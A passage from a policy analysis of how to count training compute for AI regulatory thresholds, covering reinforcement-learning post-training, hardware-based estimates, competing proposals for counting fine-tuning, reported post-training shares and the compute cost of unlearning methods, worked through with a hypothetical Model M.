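where G is the number of tokens generated, U the number used in updates and R the number of parameters in the reward model. The 8 combines the update with the reference model's pass, assuming that the reference model reads only the rollouts the developer keeps.

Some training methods have no backward pass. In evolution strategies, the developer makes many slightly altered copies of the model, has each one generate answers, and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored best. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* counts 2P per token for this method, all of it for generation. A rule that counted forward and backward passes but left out generation would count almost none of the compute used in this training.

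### Model M after reinforcement learning

After pre-training with 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, Model M goes through reinforcement learning with GRPO. It generates 7.2 trillion tokens, the developer trains on all of them, and a program scores the answers. Each 2P per token comes to

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (7.2 × 10^12) = 5.76 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Steps in the count | Per token | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Total with pre-training (FLOP) |
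| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updates only | 6P | 1.73 × 10^25 | 8.93 × 10^25 |
| Updates and generation | 8P | 2.30 × 10^25 | 9.50 × 10^25 |
| Updates, generation and reference model | 10P | 2.88 × 10^25 | 1.008 × 10^26 |

Model M is just above the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws if everything counts, but about 11% below it if only the updates count.

Model M crosses the threshold only because of the reference model's pass, and many developers now train without a reference model. Two companies could produce equally capable models from the same number of tokens, and only the one that used a reference model to check for drift would cross the threshold. Replacing the reference model with a judge as large as Model M would also take the total over the threshold. A reward model with 70 billion parameters would add only 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so without a reference model the total would stay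 below the threshold, at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Discarded tokens could affect the total more than all of this. If the developer had to generate three times as many tokens to get 7.2 trillion worth training on, generation would take 1.73 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as the updates. The full count would then be 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP, while counting only the updates would still give 8.93 × 10^25.

### Why chip-hours can mislead

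The alternative is to count from the hardware. In Annex A.2 of its guidelines, the Commission gives the formula

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed and U their utilisation, the share of peak speed they actually reached. (U here has nothing to do with the trained tokens above.) A provider can read the first three from an invoice and a data sheet, but utilisation takes measurement or guesswork. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a database of AI models that this research institute maintains, puts it at 30–50% for large training runs. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60%.

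Those ranges describe training on existing text, where the chip can process thousands of tokens at once because they are all available from the start. A model generating text must finish each token before starting the next. At every step the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory but performs only two operations with each parameter per rollout, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Processing many rollouts together helps because the chip can use each fetch for all of them, but each unfinished rollout also takes up memory. Rollouts also differ in length, and chips can stand idle while the longest ones finish. Besta and colleagues describe ways to use this idle time, such as scoring finished answers while the model is still generating others. Utilisation depends heavily on how well a company has built its system, so no single assumed figure will be accurate for every company.

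Suppose that Model M's developer uses the same 20,000 H100 chips as in pre-training, and that they reach 10% of peak speed during generation and 50% during everything else. Generation accounts for only a fifth of the operations but takes about 34 days, and the rest takes about 27 days. An inspector who knows only that the chips ran for 61 days, and assumes 50% utilisation throughout, would calculate 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The actual total is 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP, and average utilisation is 28%.

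If the run had used 5 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning instead of 7.2 trillion, the mistake would change Model M's legal status. The full count would be 9.2 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold, but the inspector's method would give 1.08 × 10^26, above it.

Measuring utilisation separately for each phase would fix this, and the Commission's formula allows it. But the usual measure compares the number of tokens processed per second with the number the chips could process at peak speed. That second number depends on how many operations each token takes, so a provider must count operations before it can measure utilisation this way. Peak speed also varies with the number format. Chips typically run 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so a developer that generates in one format and trains in the other needs two values of H.

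Erben and colleagues still prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because it is simple and works for any training technique. They compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They therefore suggest that providers report both estimates and that regulators take the geometric mean. For the 5-trillion-token run, the geometric mean of 9.2 × 10^25 and 10.8 × 10^25 is 9.97 × 10^25, which is very close to the threshold.

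They concede, though, that the hardware method can't show which technique used which operations. Under a rule that excludes some activities, as the Commission's does, a provider using this method could separate the excluded activities only by running them on different chips. Counting operations works better for reinforcement learning under such a rule, since developers can log how many tokens they generate and train on. Chip-hours are more useful for checking that nobody has left out a large run.

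### The 30% margin

The Commission lets a provider estimate compute by any method, provided that, in the provider's best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission says it allows this margin partly because compute is hard to predict before training ends.

For Model M, the margin is larger than the entire difference that the disputed counting choices make to the estimate. It gives a range of 7.1 × 10^25 to 1.31 × 10^26 for an estimate of 1.008 × 10^26, and a range of 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.16 × 10^26 for an estimate of 8.93 × 10^25. Each range includes the other estimate, and both include 10^26.

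This is only an illustration for Model M, because the margin comes from EU guidance and the model is far above the EU's threshold however its compute is counted. The state laws that use 10^26 have no such margin. But a model with a tenth of Model M's parameters and the same token counts would have totals a tenth as large, 1.008 × 10^25 and 8.93 × 10^24, one above and one below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

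The 30% margin allows for uncertainty about a quantity, so it doesn't entitle the smaller model's provider to leave out generation and reference-model passes that it knows it ran. But a regulator who saw only the reported total couldn't tell whether the provider had left them out, because the total without them is well within 30% of the total with them. A provider whose true total was 10^25 could report 7.7 × 10^24 and still be within the margin. Annex A.2 has no rule for an estimate whose margin extends across a threshold, so the documented assumptions matter more than the reported total.

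### Industry and research practice

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published its *Issue Brief* (2024) on measuring training compute before the Commission issued its guidelines. The brief accepts both methods but describes counting from the architecture as more precise and often preferable. Like the later EU guidelines, it advises developers to count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, and to leave out recomputed activations and abandoned versions of a model.

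The Forum is stricter than the Commission about approximations and accepts them only if together they change the total by less than 5%. Under this rule, Model M's developer could not leave out the reference model's pass, which makes up 5.7% of the full count. Even 6P might fail because it leaves out attention, which would account for about 7% of Model M's true total if pre-training used texts of 8,000 tokens and reinforcement learning used rollouts of 32,000. The Forum's examples of acceptable omissions are smaller items, such as the operations that normalise values between layers.

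The brief has no principle for counting the rollouts or reference models used in reinforcement learning. It excludes abandoned versions because the final model contains no information from them, and a developer could give the same reason for excluding a group of rollouts that it dropped because every answer received the same score. If more than one fine-tuned version of the same base model exceeds a threshold, the Forum wants developers to report only the best one in each six-month period. Model M's developer would therefore report either the programming version or the medical version, whichever it judged better.

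Epoch AI counts training compute for research, not for legal compliance. In its database, training compute includes pre-training and any existing models used as components, while fine-tuning compute has its own column. A footnote in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with policy staff at Google DeepMind, describes a different practice, in which Epoch adds pre-training and post-training together and leaves out other uses, such as generating synthetic data. The entry for Model M might therefore show 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP with reinforcement learning listed separately, or a single figure for pre-training and reinforcement learning combined. Anyone who uses the database to count models above a legal threshold should check both columns.

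Even for estimates it labels "confident", Epoch gives only a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of three. For Model M, that range would be 3.4 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. This is precise enough for studying how training compute grows over the years, but not for determining whether the model is above or below 10^26 FLOP.

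## Whether post-training should count

Developers can use a formula to calculate the number of operations in a round of fine-tuning, but researchers disagree about whether a law should add them to the total. They have defended three proposals: leave post-training out, count it once it is large, or count it along with all the other compute the project uses. All three date from 2024 or early 2025, when developers had published few figures on reinforcement learning. Newer figures make it possible to test some of the proposals' assumptions.

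### Pre-training only

Heim and Koessler would count only the large pre-training run toward the threshold. They disagree with recital 111 of the AI Act, which also counts fine-tuning. Their first argument is that the scaling laws that justify compute thresholds relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute, so the laws do not cover a total that includes other kinds of training.

Heim and Koessler thought counting post-training compute would make little difference, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute. They also considered it impractical to measure. A developer may fine-tune one pre-trained model many times, and other companies may fine-tune it further. If every version needed a new count, and perhaps a new report and new evaluations, the rules would burden each company more and apply to many more companies.

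They accept that post-training can make a model much more capable, but they would allow for this when setting the threshold. A regulator worried about what ChatGPT can do would start from the pre-training compute of the model behind ChatGPT, so that the threshold already reflects what post-training adds. The regulator could lower the threshold by a factor of ten or so to allow for better post-training methods in future. Developers would still evaluate the enhanced model, and repeat the evaluation from time to time.

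A lower threshold on pre-training compute works if post-training improves every model by a similar factor, because the models with the most pre-training compute are then still the most capable. Heim and Koessler expected roughly this. They thought post-training was unlikely to let a model catch up with one that had orders of magnitude more pre-training. But the threshold would cover either both or neither of two models from the same pre-training run, even if one then had a week of fine-tuning and the other had months of reinforcement learning.

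A rule of this kind also has to define where pre-training ends, which is getting harder. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a "mid-training" stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning. This stage uses ordinary text and code together with records of AI agents carrying out tasks. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) goes further and mixes mid-training data into the reinforcement learning updates. At almost every compute budget, this did better on the paper's tests of generalisation than keeping the stages separate. If developers adopt the method, there will be no clear point at which to stop counting.

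A developer near the threshold could also exploit the boundary between pre-training and later stages. Suppose a model needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training on text. If its developer calls the last quarter of that training "mid-training", the pre-training total falls to 9 × 10^25, below the American threshold, without any change to the model.

### The 15% proposal

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) warns of a similar manoeuvre. A developer with a model below the threshold wants a better one, but training it from scratch would exceed the threshold. The developer instead continues training the old model on general-purpose data and calls this fine-tuning. The paper discusses Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which left it unclear whether that compute counted.

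Counting all fine-tuning would close the loophole, but Pistillo and Villalobos think it would cover far too much. Some fine-tuning runs use less than 0.01% as much compute as pre-training. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the compute used to train the original model. They would add the compute of smaller runs together so that a developer couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a long run into several short ones.

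The 15% comes from a calculation of the smallest improvement that a developer could reliably detect. The data come from the 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in the loss there at about 1%, so an improvement has to be about 2% before one can be 95% confident that it is real. They then use Chinchilla's scaling law, taking loss to be proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, and work out how much extra compute lowers the loss by 2%:

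0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

The answer is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

This calculation describes the effect of more pre-training and includes no fine-tuning runs. The result also depends on how noisy the measurement is. If the random variation were 0.5%, the result would be 7%. The exponent is doubtful too. Chinchilla's formula includes a constant loss that no amount of training removes, and the −0.15 seems to describe only the rest. If so, 14.4% more compute would lower the total loss by much less than 2%.

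The paper also gives examples of small runs with large effects. It charts three families of fine-tuned models to show how much fine-tuning can improve test scores, and in all three, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute. A footnote cites a method that drastically improved performance using 0.1% to 1% of the training compute. The data therefore don't support the idea that runs below 15% have no important effects.

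The rule is easier to defend as an administrative cut-off than by its derivation. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it gives a different result from counting all fine-tuning only if pre-training alone took between 8.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Below that range, any fine-tuning large enough to take the total past 10^26 is also more than 15% of pre-training, so it counts anyway. Regulators could ignore tens of thousands of small runs, and any model the rule missed would be at most 15% over the threshold. Model M's 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning is 40% of its pre-training compute, so all of it counts and the total is 1.008 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

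Pistillo and Villalobos seem to have made an error in their example. They write that, under their rule, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would be covered by the American threshold of 10^26. But fine-tuning with 15% of the model's original compute would bring the total to only about 1.7 × 10^25. Reaching the threshold would require fine-tuning with almost six times the original compute.

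### Everything a project spends

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute that a developer uses on a project, because exempting an activity gives developers a reason to move work into it. Their count includes preparing datasets, training teacher models for distillation, and training versions of the model that the developer later abandons. It even includes multiplications by zero, which some training methods produce in large numbers. Chips perform these even though they are unnecessary in theory.

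On this view, several of the exclusions in the previous sections are loopholes. Casper and colleagues criticise the Frontier Model Forum for leaving out recomputed activations and discarded branches. Their own, narrower exceptions cover work that only reduces risk and open resources that a developer gets from others for free.

Casper and colleagues give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to train. V3 had learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model, R1, and that figure did not include R1's training. They conclude that the true cost was much greater.

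Abandoned runs show why the principle is attractive. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a mixture of experts, in which a router chooses which sub-networks handle each token. *MiMo-V2.6* compares two reinforcement learning runs, one that trained the router and one that froze it. In the first, the share of nearly idle sub-networks rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps, so Xiaomi kept the router frozen. The failed run contributed no parameters to the finished model, but Xiaomi applied what it learned when training that model. The Commission would probably treat the run as exploratory research and leave its compute out of the total.

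Exploratory runs are common in post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says that post-training took about nine days and that the developers ran each stage several times to find good settings. They had less theory to guide them than in pre-training, particularly for reinforcement learning.

Counting all development compute can also reverse the order of two models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included. The second ranking puts the newer model first, as one would hope, but perhaps just because OpenAI's research budget had grown. According to Epoch AI's projections, OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. When a company's research budget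 grows that fast, almost any new model will take more total compute to develop than the last one.

The link between compute and capability is also weaker under this principle. If one team wastes half its compute and another trains the same model without a mistake, the first reports twice as much. Much research also serves several models at once, so developers would have to divide its compute between them. Casper and colleagues accept that such grey areas will remain and propose that developers explain their choices in an itemised report that others can audit. A legislature that adopted the principle would probably also need a higher threshold, because regulators judge how many models a threshold covers from published compute estimates, which mostly leave out experiments and failed runs.

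### How large post-training has become

Post-training's share of training compute grew more than fiftyfold in about a year across DeepSeek models built on the same base. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) for post-training out of 2.788 million, or about 0.2%. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts at 3.75% of pre-training. By the end of 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost".

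The last figure, 10%, may leave out the training of specialist models. DeepSeek first trained these models for six fields, such as mathematics and programming, each with large amounts of reinforcement learning. It then used them to write training data for V3.2. The report does not specify whether the 10% includes them.

The R1-Zero figure also weakens Casper and colleagues' example. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, 100,000 GPU-hours cost $200,000. If R1 needed a similar number and started from the same base model as V3, adding its reinforcement learning would raise V3's reported cost by less than 4%. The principle may still be right, but the omission was probably small in this case.

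Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero was much higher, at one-fifth of pre-training compute. Epoch AI counts operations and DeepSeek counted hours, but counting operations should give a lower share. In its cost calculations, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of peak speed in pre-training and only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, so an hour of reinforcement learning usually contains fewer operations. DeepSeek's hours are better evidence than an outside estimate, and they suggest a share below 3.75%.

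Epoch AI guesses that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1-high, an early reasoning model, took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. It also estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. Growth that fast can't last long, because reasoning training would soon need more chips than any company has. DeepSeek's share grew more slowly than that, unless V3.2's budget was far above the 10% DeepSeek reported.

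xAI stated that it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported. That is a ratio between two models, not a share of pre-training. Some observers read a slide from the launch as showing equal amounts of pre-training and reinforcement learning, but it was unclear whether xAI meant chip time or operations. If it meant chip time, the midpoints of Epoch AI's utilisation ranges would make reinforcement learning about half as large as pre-training in FLOP. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training at 246 million GPU-hours in total, but this estimate rests on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3.

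The largest post-training shares of compute come from Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that post-training took more compute than pre-training the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor states that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning, almost six times as much as the base model used. The base was Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's "additional training" may include more pre-training, so the 85% is not a figure for reinforcement learning alone.

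*MiMo-V2.6* reports that reinforcement learning for the Pro model cost $2.6 million, of which 43.8% went on generating rollouts, 43.5% on training and 12.7% on grading. How this compares with pre-training depends heavily on the unit used. Xiaomi pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens for V3, which has a similar number of active parameters. At that rate and $2 per GPU-hour, pre-training would have cost about $11 million, which would make reinforcement learning about a quarter as expensive.

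The share is far smaller when measured in tokens. Each step of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning trained on at most 3.7 billion tokens, and Xiaomi's timeline of the run covers 30 steps. If that was the whole run, the model trained on at most about 110 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the number in pre-training. This comparison misses the operations added by rollouts, grading and very long texts, but they are unlikely to bring the share in FLOP near a quarter. The chips probably ran far below peak speed for much of the time.

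| Model | Post-training compared with pre-training | Unit | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-high | Under 10%, reasoning training only | FLOP | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | GPU-hours | Stated by the developer |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75%, reinforcement learning only | GPU-hours | Developer's hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 20%, reinforcement learning only | FLOP | Outside estimate |
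| Grok 4 | Unknown; ten times Grok 3's reinforcement learning | Unclear | Stated by the developer |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Cost | Stated by the developer |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Unspecified | Stated by the developer |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570%, including other additional training | Unspecified | Calculated from a stated 85% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | About 25%, reinforcement learning only | Dollars | Calculated from stated spending and an assumed pre-training cost |
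| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | About 0.4%, reinforcement learning only | Tokens | Calculated from stated figures, assuming 30 steps |

The table has no developer's figure for a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. As far as public sources show, these companies have not published how much compute post-training takes relative to pre-training for their current models, or the totals needed to calculate it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether post-training takes 5% or 100% of pre-training compute in the models that compute thresholds mainly target.

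Heim and Koessler's second argument was reasonable in 2024, but it no longer holds as a general rule. If post-training takes 1% of pre-training compute, counting it can change whether a model crosses the threshold only if the model is already within 1% of it. At 10%, counting it can change the result for any model with more than 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training. If the two stages use equal compute, as they roughly did for Composer 1.5, that figure falls to 5 × 10^25.

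### What a FLOP of post-training buys

A total in FLOP gives every operation equal weight. Epoch AI argues that reasoning training improves current models much more per operation than further pre-training would. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos's version of the scaling law supports this, since 10% more compute would lower the loss by only about 1.4%, too little for them to detect.

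The comparison is weakened by Epoch AI's uncertainty about whether OpenAI built o1-high from GPT-4o. o1-high also thinks for longer before it answers, so part of the improvement comes from compute spent on each question. R1-Zero is a better test because its base model is known. During reinforcement learning, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. That training took 3.75% as many hours as pre-training, and Pistillo and Villalobos would count nothing below 15%.

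Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers, but *MiMo-V2.6* reports gains on broader work. During reinforcement learning, the Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The model also improved at office workflows and building websites. Its answers generally grew longer as its scores rose, so here too some of the gain may come from extra thinking.

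The security tests matter more to a regulator. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack, Xiaomi's previous Pro model scored 16.6 and the new one scored 47.9. Xiaomi also changed other parts of the training, so not all of the gain can be attributed to reinforcement learning. Only 4% of the reinforcement learning tasks were about security.

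Researchers know less about the effects of greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* notes that the field has no standard recipe like the one that makes pre-training predictable. It proposes a curve in which performance rises with compute and then levels off towards a ceiling, and found that this curve could predict a run's final performance from the early part of training. This finding begins to provide the empirical basis that Heim and Koessler found missing. The curve also implies that each additional FLOP improves performance less as a run approaches its ceiling.

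The ceiling seems to depend on pre-training. In experiments on a family of models with 20 million parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that models pre-trained on more tokens had higher ceilings in reinforcement learning. Model M is 20,000 times larger, so the exact relationship may not carry over. But if something similar holds at its size, the value of a FLOP of reinforcement learning depends on the model being trained, so no fixed value can be right.

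Studies of how to divide compute among training stages disagree about large runs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that pre-training is the better use of a small compute budget, and that reinforcement learning should get a growing share as the budget rises. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which uses a simplified mathematical model of training, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, while pre-training gets the largest share. Neither result conflicts with Cursor's 85%, because Cursor started from a model that another company had already pre-trained and so had good reason to spend most of its own compute on post-training.

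The extra value of post-training may also shrink as companies adjust. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run partly to the better returns that OpenAI could get from post-training at the time. A developer in that position should move compute into post-training until another FLOP there is worth no more than another FLOP of pre-training. The earlier post-training FLOP would still have been worth more, so simply adding pre-training and post-training FLOP would still understate what post-training contributed.

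### What weighting would require

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed expressing such differences in a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pre-training compute to get the same improvement. Heim and Koessler cite this work for the estimate that enhancements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The estimate predates today's reasoning models, and it covers techniques that involve little or no training, such as giving a model tools.

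Adding post-training compute to pre-training compute can greatly understate how much post-training improves a model. Suppose post-training gives Model M a compute-equivalent gain of 5, so that it performs like a model with 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. If post-training took 1% of pre-training compute, the sum is 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. If it took 40%, the sum is 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP. Both sums are far below the equivalent figure of 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

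A regulator could try to correct the sum by giving post-training a weight,

w = (g − 1) / s,

where g is the compute-equivalent gain and s is post-training compute as a share of pre-training compute. The weight w is the number of pre-training FLOP that each FLOP of post-training is worth. With g = 5, it is 400 when post-training takes 1% and 10 when it takes 40%. A single weight written into law would therefore be wrong by a large factor for one of these two versions of Model M.

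To find the right weight, a developer would need a comparison model with more pre-training and no reasoning training. For the largest models, that could mean a training run several times bigger than any the developer has done, solely to calculate the weight. The weight would also depend on the test. R1-Zero improved greatly at competition mathematics, but its gain in knowledge of law or medicine, for example, could be much smaller. A regulator would have to choose which abilities matter, and developers would learn which tests determined their legal status.

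*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* treats reinforcement learning compute as a budget that a developer divides between a larger model, more rollouts, more updates and better feedback. This split affects the result, so two runs with the same number of FLOP can improve a model by different amounts. Setting a useful weight for this compute would require knowing the split, preferably before the run starts, because a developer has to know early whether the law applies.

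These difficulties explain why Heim and Koessler call "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods, a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. The difficulties are reasons not to calculate precise weights, but they don't justify leaving post-training out, which gives it a weight of zero. If a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds at least as much capability as a FLOP of pre-training, adding the two together understates the model's capability, and counting only pre-training understates it more.

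### Selecting models for scrutiny

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the total does not need to measure capability exactly. Heim and Koessler treat it as only an initial filter and rely on evaluations of the finished model to show what it can do. Epoch AI makes the same point and adds that the most capable models will probably still come from the developers who use the most compute. Errors in the count do not matter as long as those models are well above the threshold.

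The reply is strongest for models that the threshold includes by mistake. Their developers do some extra paperwork and testing, and under the AI Act a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it has passed 10^25 FLOP. A capable model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because nothing prompts anyone to evaluate it. Epoch AI warns that if post-training keeps its high returns at larger scales, a future model could use a fraction of the threshold's compute and still be far more capable than the models the threshold was meant for.

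MiMo-V2.6-Pro may already come close to matching leading models on some tasks while staying below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP. It has 42 billion active parameters, so pre-training on 30 trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's report on the model, gives its DeepSWE score as 71.9, against 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model is ahead of both on a test of office automation and well behind them on ExploitBench. The report does not give the length of mid-training. About 10 trillion tokens of it would bring the total to 10^25 FLOP, and generating private synthetic data would count as well, so the model may be above or below the threshold. Reinforcement learning, which produced much of the gain on DeepSWE, probably added too little compute to change which side it is on.

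No method of counting post-training at face value would reliably catch such a model. A lower threshold would, but it would also catch many weaker models with the same amount of pre-training. In the EU, the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute, including its number of users. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model by its compute alone, so their laws don't cover a model that stays below 10^26 operations, however capable it becomes.

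## What unlearning costs

Unlearning can take less than 0.001% of a model's pre-training compute, or as much compute as pre-training itself. The methods that use the least compute are short fine-tuning runs with an unusual objective. They change how the model responds to certain texts but often leave the knowledge in its parameters. The methods that use the most retrain much or all of the model.

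Researchers use "unlearning" to mean both removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). A developer's statement that it has unlearned something therefore doesn't indicate how much compute it used.

### Short passes over a forget set

Gradient ascent runs an ordinary training step on the forget set, at the usual 6P FLOP per token, but moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so that the loss rises. On its own, gradient ascent often wrecks the model's other abilities, as *ICU-Bench* (2026) found with models that handle both images and text. Adding ordinary training on the retain set gives a method known as gradient difference, which costs

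C ≈ 6 × P × (F + K),

where F is the number of tokens the model processes from the forget set and K the number from the retain set, including repeats.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tried this to remove Korean from a 100-million-parameter model they had trained on English and Korean. After 100 steps, the model's loss on Korean had risen from 3.5 to about 35, while its loss on English had barely changed. A loss of 35 is much worse than random guessing, because the model had learned to avoid the right answer. Another method, maximising entropy, uses a more sensible target, which is for the model to treat every possible next token in the forget text as equally likely. This brought the loss on Korean to 12.4, about the level of random guessing. It also takes 6P of compute per token, since it doesn't need a second model to work out the target.

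Preference-style methods use a second model, a frozen copy of the original. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats each text to be forgotten as an answer that people have rejected, and compares the probabilities that the current model and the frozen copy assign to it. As the current model's probability falls further below the copy's, the training updates become weaker, which helps prevent the collapse that gradient ascent can cause. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also works for unlearning if the developer pairs each unwanted answer with a better one.

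Like the reference model in reinforcement learning, the frozen copy adds 2P per token. If it reads both sets, the cost is

C ≈ 8 × P × (F + K).

A developer who runs the copy only on the forget set saves 2P on each retain token. Because the copy never changes, a developer who trains on the same text several times can also store the copy's probabilities after the first pass and reuse them.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) comes from the 2024 paper that introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge in subjects such as biology and computer security. RMU trains the model so that forget text pushes the activations in certain layers towards a random direction, which leaves little useful information for later layers. On retain text, it keeps the activations close to those of the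 original model.

RMU can cost less per token than gradient ascent, because neither the model nor the frozen copy has to run beyond the last layer that the method uses. If the layers it updates come just before that point, the cost is

C ≈ 2 × f × P × (F + 2 × K) + 4 × u × P × (F + K),

where f is the share of the model's layers up to that point and u the share that the method updates. K counts twice in the first term because both models read the retain text. Suppose Model M's developer stops at layer 40 of 130 and updates layers 35 to 40. A forget token then takes about 0.8P and a retain token about 1.4P. A simpler program that runs every layer of both models would take about 4.2P for a retain token.

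### Distilling and retraining

Lee and colleagues also tested whether changing a model's outputs removes its knowledge. They trained one model on English alone, then trained the English-and-Korean model to imitate it until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the imitator learned the language much faster than the English-only model. They then trained a new model with random parameters to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the model it imitated. The first imitator must have kept something useful in its old parameters, although its outputs didn't show it.

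A developer with a finished model usually lacks a teacher model that never learned the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore create a teacher with an unlearning pass that takes little compute, then train a new student model to imitate it. The suppressed knowledge rarely appears in the teacher's outputs, so the student has little chance to learn it.

Starting from random parameters is expensive, and their second method, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the teacher. It shrinks every parameter and adds noise:

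new parameter = (1 − α) × old parameter + α × β × noise.

The model is unchanged when α is 0 and returns to random parameters when α and β are both 1. The damaged copy is then trained to imitate the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95% of the undamaged copy's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the pre-training data once. More damage removes more of the hidden knowledge but takes longer to repair.

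For either method, the distillation costs

C ≈ (6 × P + 2 × T) × D,

where T is the number of parameters in the teacher and D the number of tokens on which the student trains. When student and teacher are the same size, this is 8P per token. The cheap pass at the start adds very little, and adding the noise takes almost no computation.

Retraining from scratch without the forget data takes 6 × P × D floating-point operations, like any pre-training run. Researchers often call it the gold standard, but Bogen and colleagues point out that it removes only the data the developer has identified, and the new model might still infer some of the missing knowledge from what remains. They also suggest batching removal requests so that one retraining run handles many, though a developer might still have to retrain the same model many times.

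### Three ways to make Model M forget

Suppose Model M's developer wants to remove its knowledge of how to make viruses more transmissible. One option is a short pass over 200 million tokens of forget and retain text, which updates all the parameters and consults a frozen copy throughout:

8 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^8) = 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

The developer could instead use UNDO. With α at 0.6, Lee and colleagues needed about 20% of the pre-training data in one experiment and 35% in another to repair the damage. For Model M, 30% is 9 trillion tokens:

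8 × (4 × 10^11) × (9 × 10^12) = 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP.

Retraining would repeat the original run with other text in place of the virology. The times below assume the 20,000 chips used for pre-training, running at half their peak speed.

| Method | Tokens | FLOP | Share of pre-training | Time | Total with the original pre-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short pass | 200 million | 6.4 × 10^20 | 0.0009% | About a minute | 7.2 × 10^25 |
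| UNDO | 9 trillion | 2.88 × 10^25 | 40% | 34 days | 1.008 × 10^26 |
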